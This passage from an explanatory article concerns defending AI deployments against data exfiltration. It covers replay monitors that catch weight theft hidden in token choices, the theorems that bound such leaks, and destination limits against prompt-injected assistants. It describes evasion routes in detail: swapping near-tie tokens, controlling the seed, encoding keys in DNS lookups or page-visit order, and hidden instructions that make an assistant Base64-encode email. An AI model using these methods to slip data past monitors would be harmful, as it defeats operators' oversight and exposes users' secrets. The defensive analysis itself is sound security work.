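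The monitor never raised a false alarm in the tests. It caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies, at rates of 0.10 to 0.18 hidden bits per token. A thief who knew the seed could restrict his changes to near-ties, and did much better:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
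| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models' outputs differed from their replays more often even when no data was being hidden, which made the thief's leak harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token and one terabyte of tokens a day, he would need about 1,130 days to move two terabytes, or 71 days with 16-fold compression. In these attacks, the accomplice outside also needed the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Withholding these from customers would block the method as tested, though a thief could probably find a slower one.

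### The theorem and what it assumes

The main theorem of Rinberg and colleagues covers a thief whose accomplice also knows the seed. Suppose the check accepts a reply of ℓ tokens only if its average surprisal, given the seed, is at most τ bits per token. For a random message of n bits,

chance of success − 2^(−n) ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n

The term 2^(−n) is the chance of guessing the message blindly. With 500 tokens and a τ of 0.1, at most 2⁵⁰ replies can pass, so a thief can send at most about 50 bits in each reply. The chance of sending a 256-bit key in one reply is negligible, but the thief could split it across six replies.

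This is the same counting bound as for perplexity filters, but knowing the seed makes the tokens so predictable that τ can be a small fraction of a bit. The theorem's formula for the false positive rate gives a value above 1 at any useful threshold, so operators have to measure that rate.

A second theorem gives a tighter limit if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. When 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the limit is a little over 0.02 bits per token. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the seed is longer than the reply and that the thief doesn't have time to search through many possible replies. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief might find prompts that produce more of these positions than usual.

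All of this depends on parts of the system that the thief must not control:

- The checking machine has to run its code correctly, and must not become a way out for the weights itself.
- The logs have to contain every message exactly as it left, and nobody may alter them later.
- The thief can't know or influence which replies the machine will check.
- The thief can't choose the seed.
- No data can leave by another route.

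Without these conditions, a thief could, for example, restart the model with new seeds and get a different honest reply each time. After about 1,000 tries, he could expect to find one whose first letters happened to encode the 10 bits he wanted, and replay would confirm every token of it.

Checking only a random sample of replies is enough to guard against a theft that takes weeks. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling gives little protection, however, to a key that can leave in a single reply.

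Replay also can't detect a leak that the model produces by working normally. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, and for the same reason it doesn't cover case A. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant convert an email to Base64, an honest server will produce the Base64 and the replay will produce it again. A perplexity filter could still flag that string if its reference model isn't given the conversation and can't decode Base64.

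The filter adds less in case B, where it is unlikely to detect the attacks in the table above, which swap the two leading candidates at a few per cent of positions. But a small reference model can score every reply before it leaves, while replay needs the full model and normally checks a sample afterwards. The filter could therefore stop a thief's first batch of raw data, and it would still work if the thief had found a way to control the seed.

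### Limits on destination

In case A, an operator can restrict which addresses the assistant may contact, what loads without the user's consent, and which secrets the assistant can access, all without examining the text.

The first measure is a list of approved addresses. The software that carries out the model's requests refuses any address not on the list, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't make the model send data to an unknown server. The check has to apply to any program the model writes as well as to its own tool calls. It also has to cover every address in a chain of redirects, because an approved site that forwards visitors elsewhere could otherwise pass the data on.

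Looking up an address can itself leak data. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), and the query eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can have the assistant's program look up a name in that domain that begins with the stolen data. Each part of a name can have up to 63 characters. Case-insensitive letters and digits can carry about 5 bits each, so a 256-bit key takes 52 characters and fits in one part. A sandbox that blocks connections but answers DNS queries for any domain can still leak data, so the operator has to apply the approved list to DNS lookups too.

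The attacker may also be able to read what is sent to an approved address. The coding assistant described earlier leaked its secrets by posting them in a public thread on a site it needed for its work. The operator would have to restrict what the assistant can do on such a site, for example by letting it read reports but not post replies without approval.

The second measure is to stop images and links from loading automatically. The chat window can block images from unapproved servers and show a link's full address before the user opens it. A user may still click a link that looks harmless.

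The third measure, keeping secrets out of the model's reach, is the most reliable where it is possible. An assistant can use a password-protected service without seeing the password. It writes the request without the password, and a separate program adds it before sending the request. The output can't contain a password the model never had, however an attacker encodes it. The operator can also separate tasks, so that an assistant reading an unfamiliar web page has no access to the user's mail. But a user who wants a summary of an email has to let the model read it, and the email then needs some other protection.

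None of these measures does much in case B, because the accomplice is a paying customer and the replies go exactly where they should.

A perplexity filter is useful for checking data sent to an approved address, such as a search query or a comment on a public site. An encoded email in a search box would look out of place. The filter could also check the names in DNS lookups, but many legitimate services use random-looking names and would cause false alarms. An attacker could get past the filter by assigning each of 64 ordinary-looking pages on an approved site a value from 0 to 63 and having the assistant open them in an order that encodes the data. Each visit would carry 6 bits, so 43 visits would be enough to send a 256-bit key without using an improbable string. This works only if the attacker can see which pages the assistant opened, and a limit on the number of requests would make it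 harder.

Destination limits can also make the filter's alarms more likely to be correct. In the earlier example of 10 million daily replies and 100 leaks, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% had a precision of 0.9%. Suppose only 1% of the replies come from sessions that have read both private data and outside material and are now sending something out, and that all 100 leaks are among them. If the filter checks only those 100,000 replies and performs equally well on them, it raises about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, and its precision rises to 47%. In practice, the filter may well perform worse, because web addresses and tool arguments are harder to score than prose.
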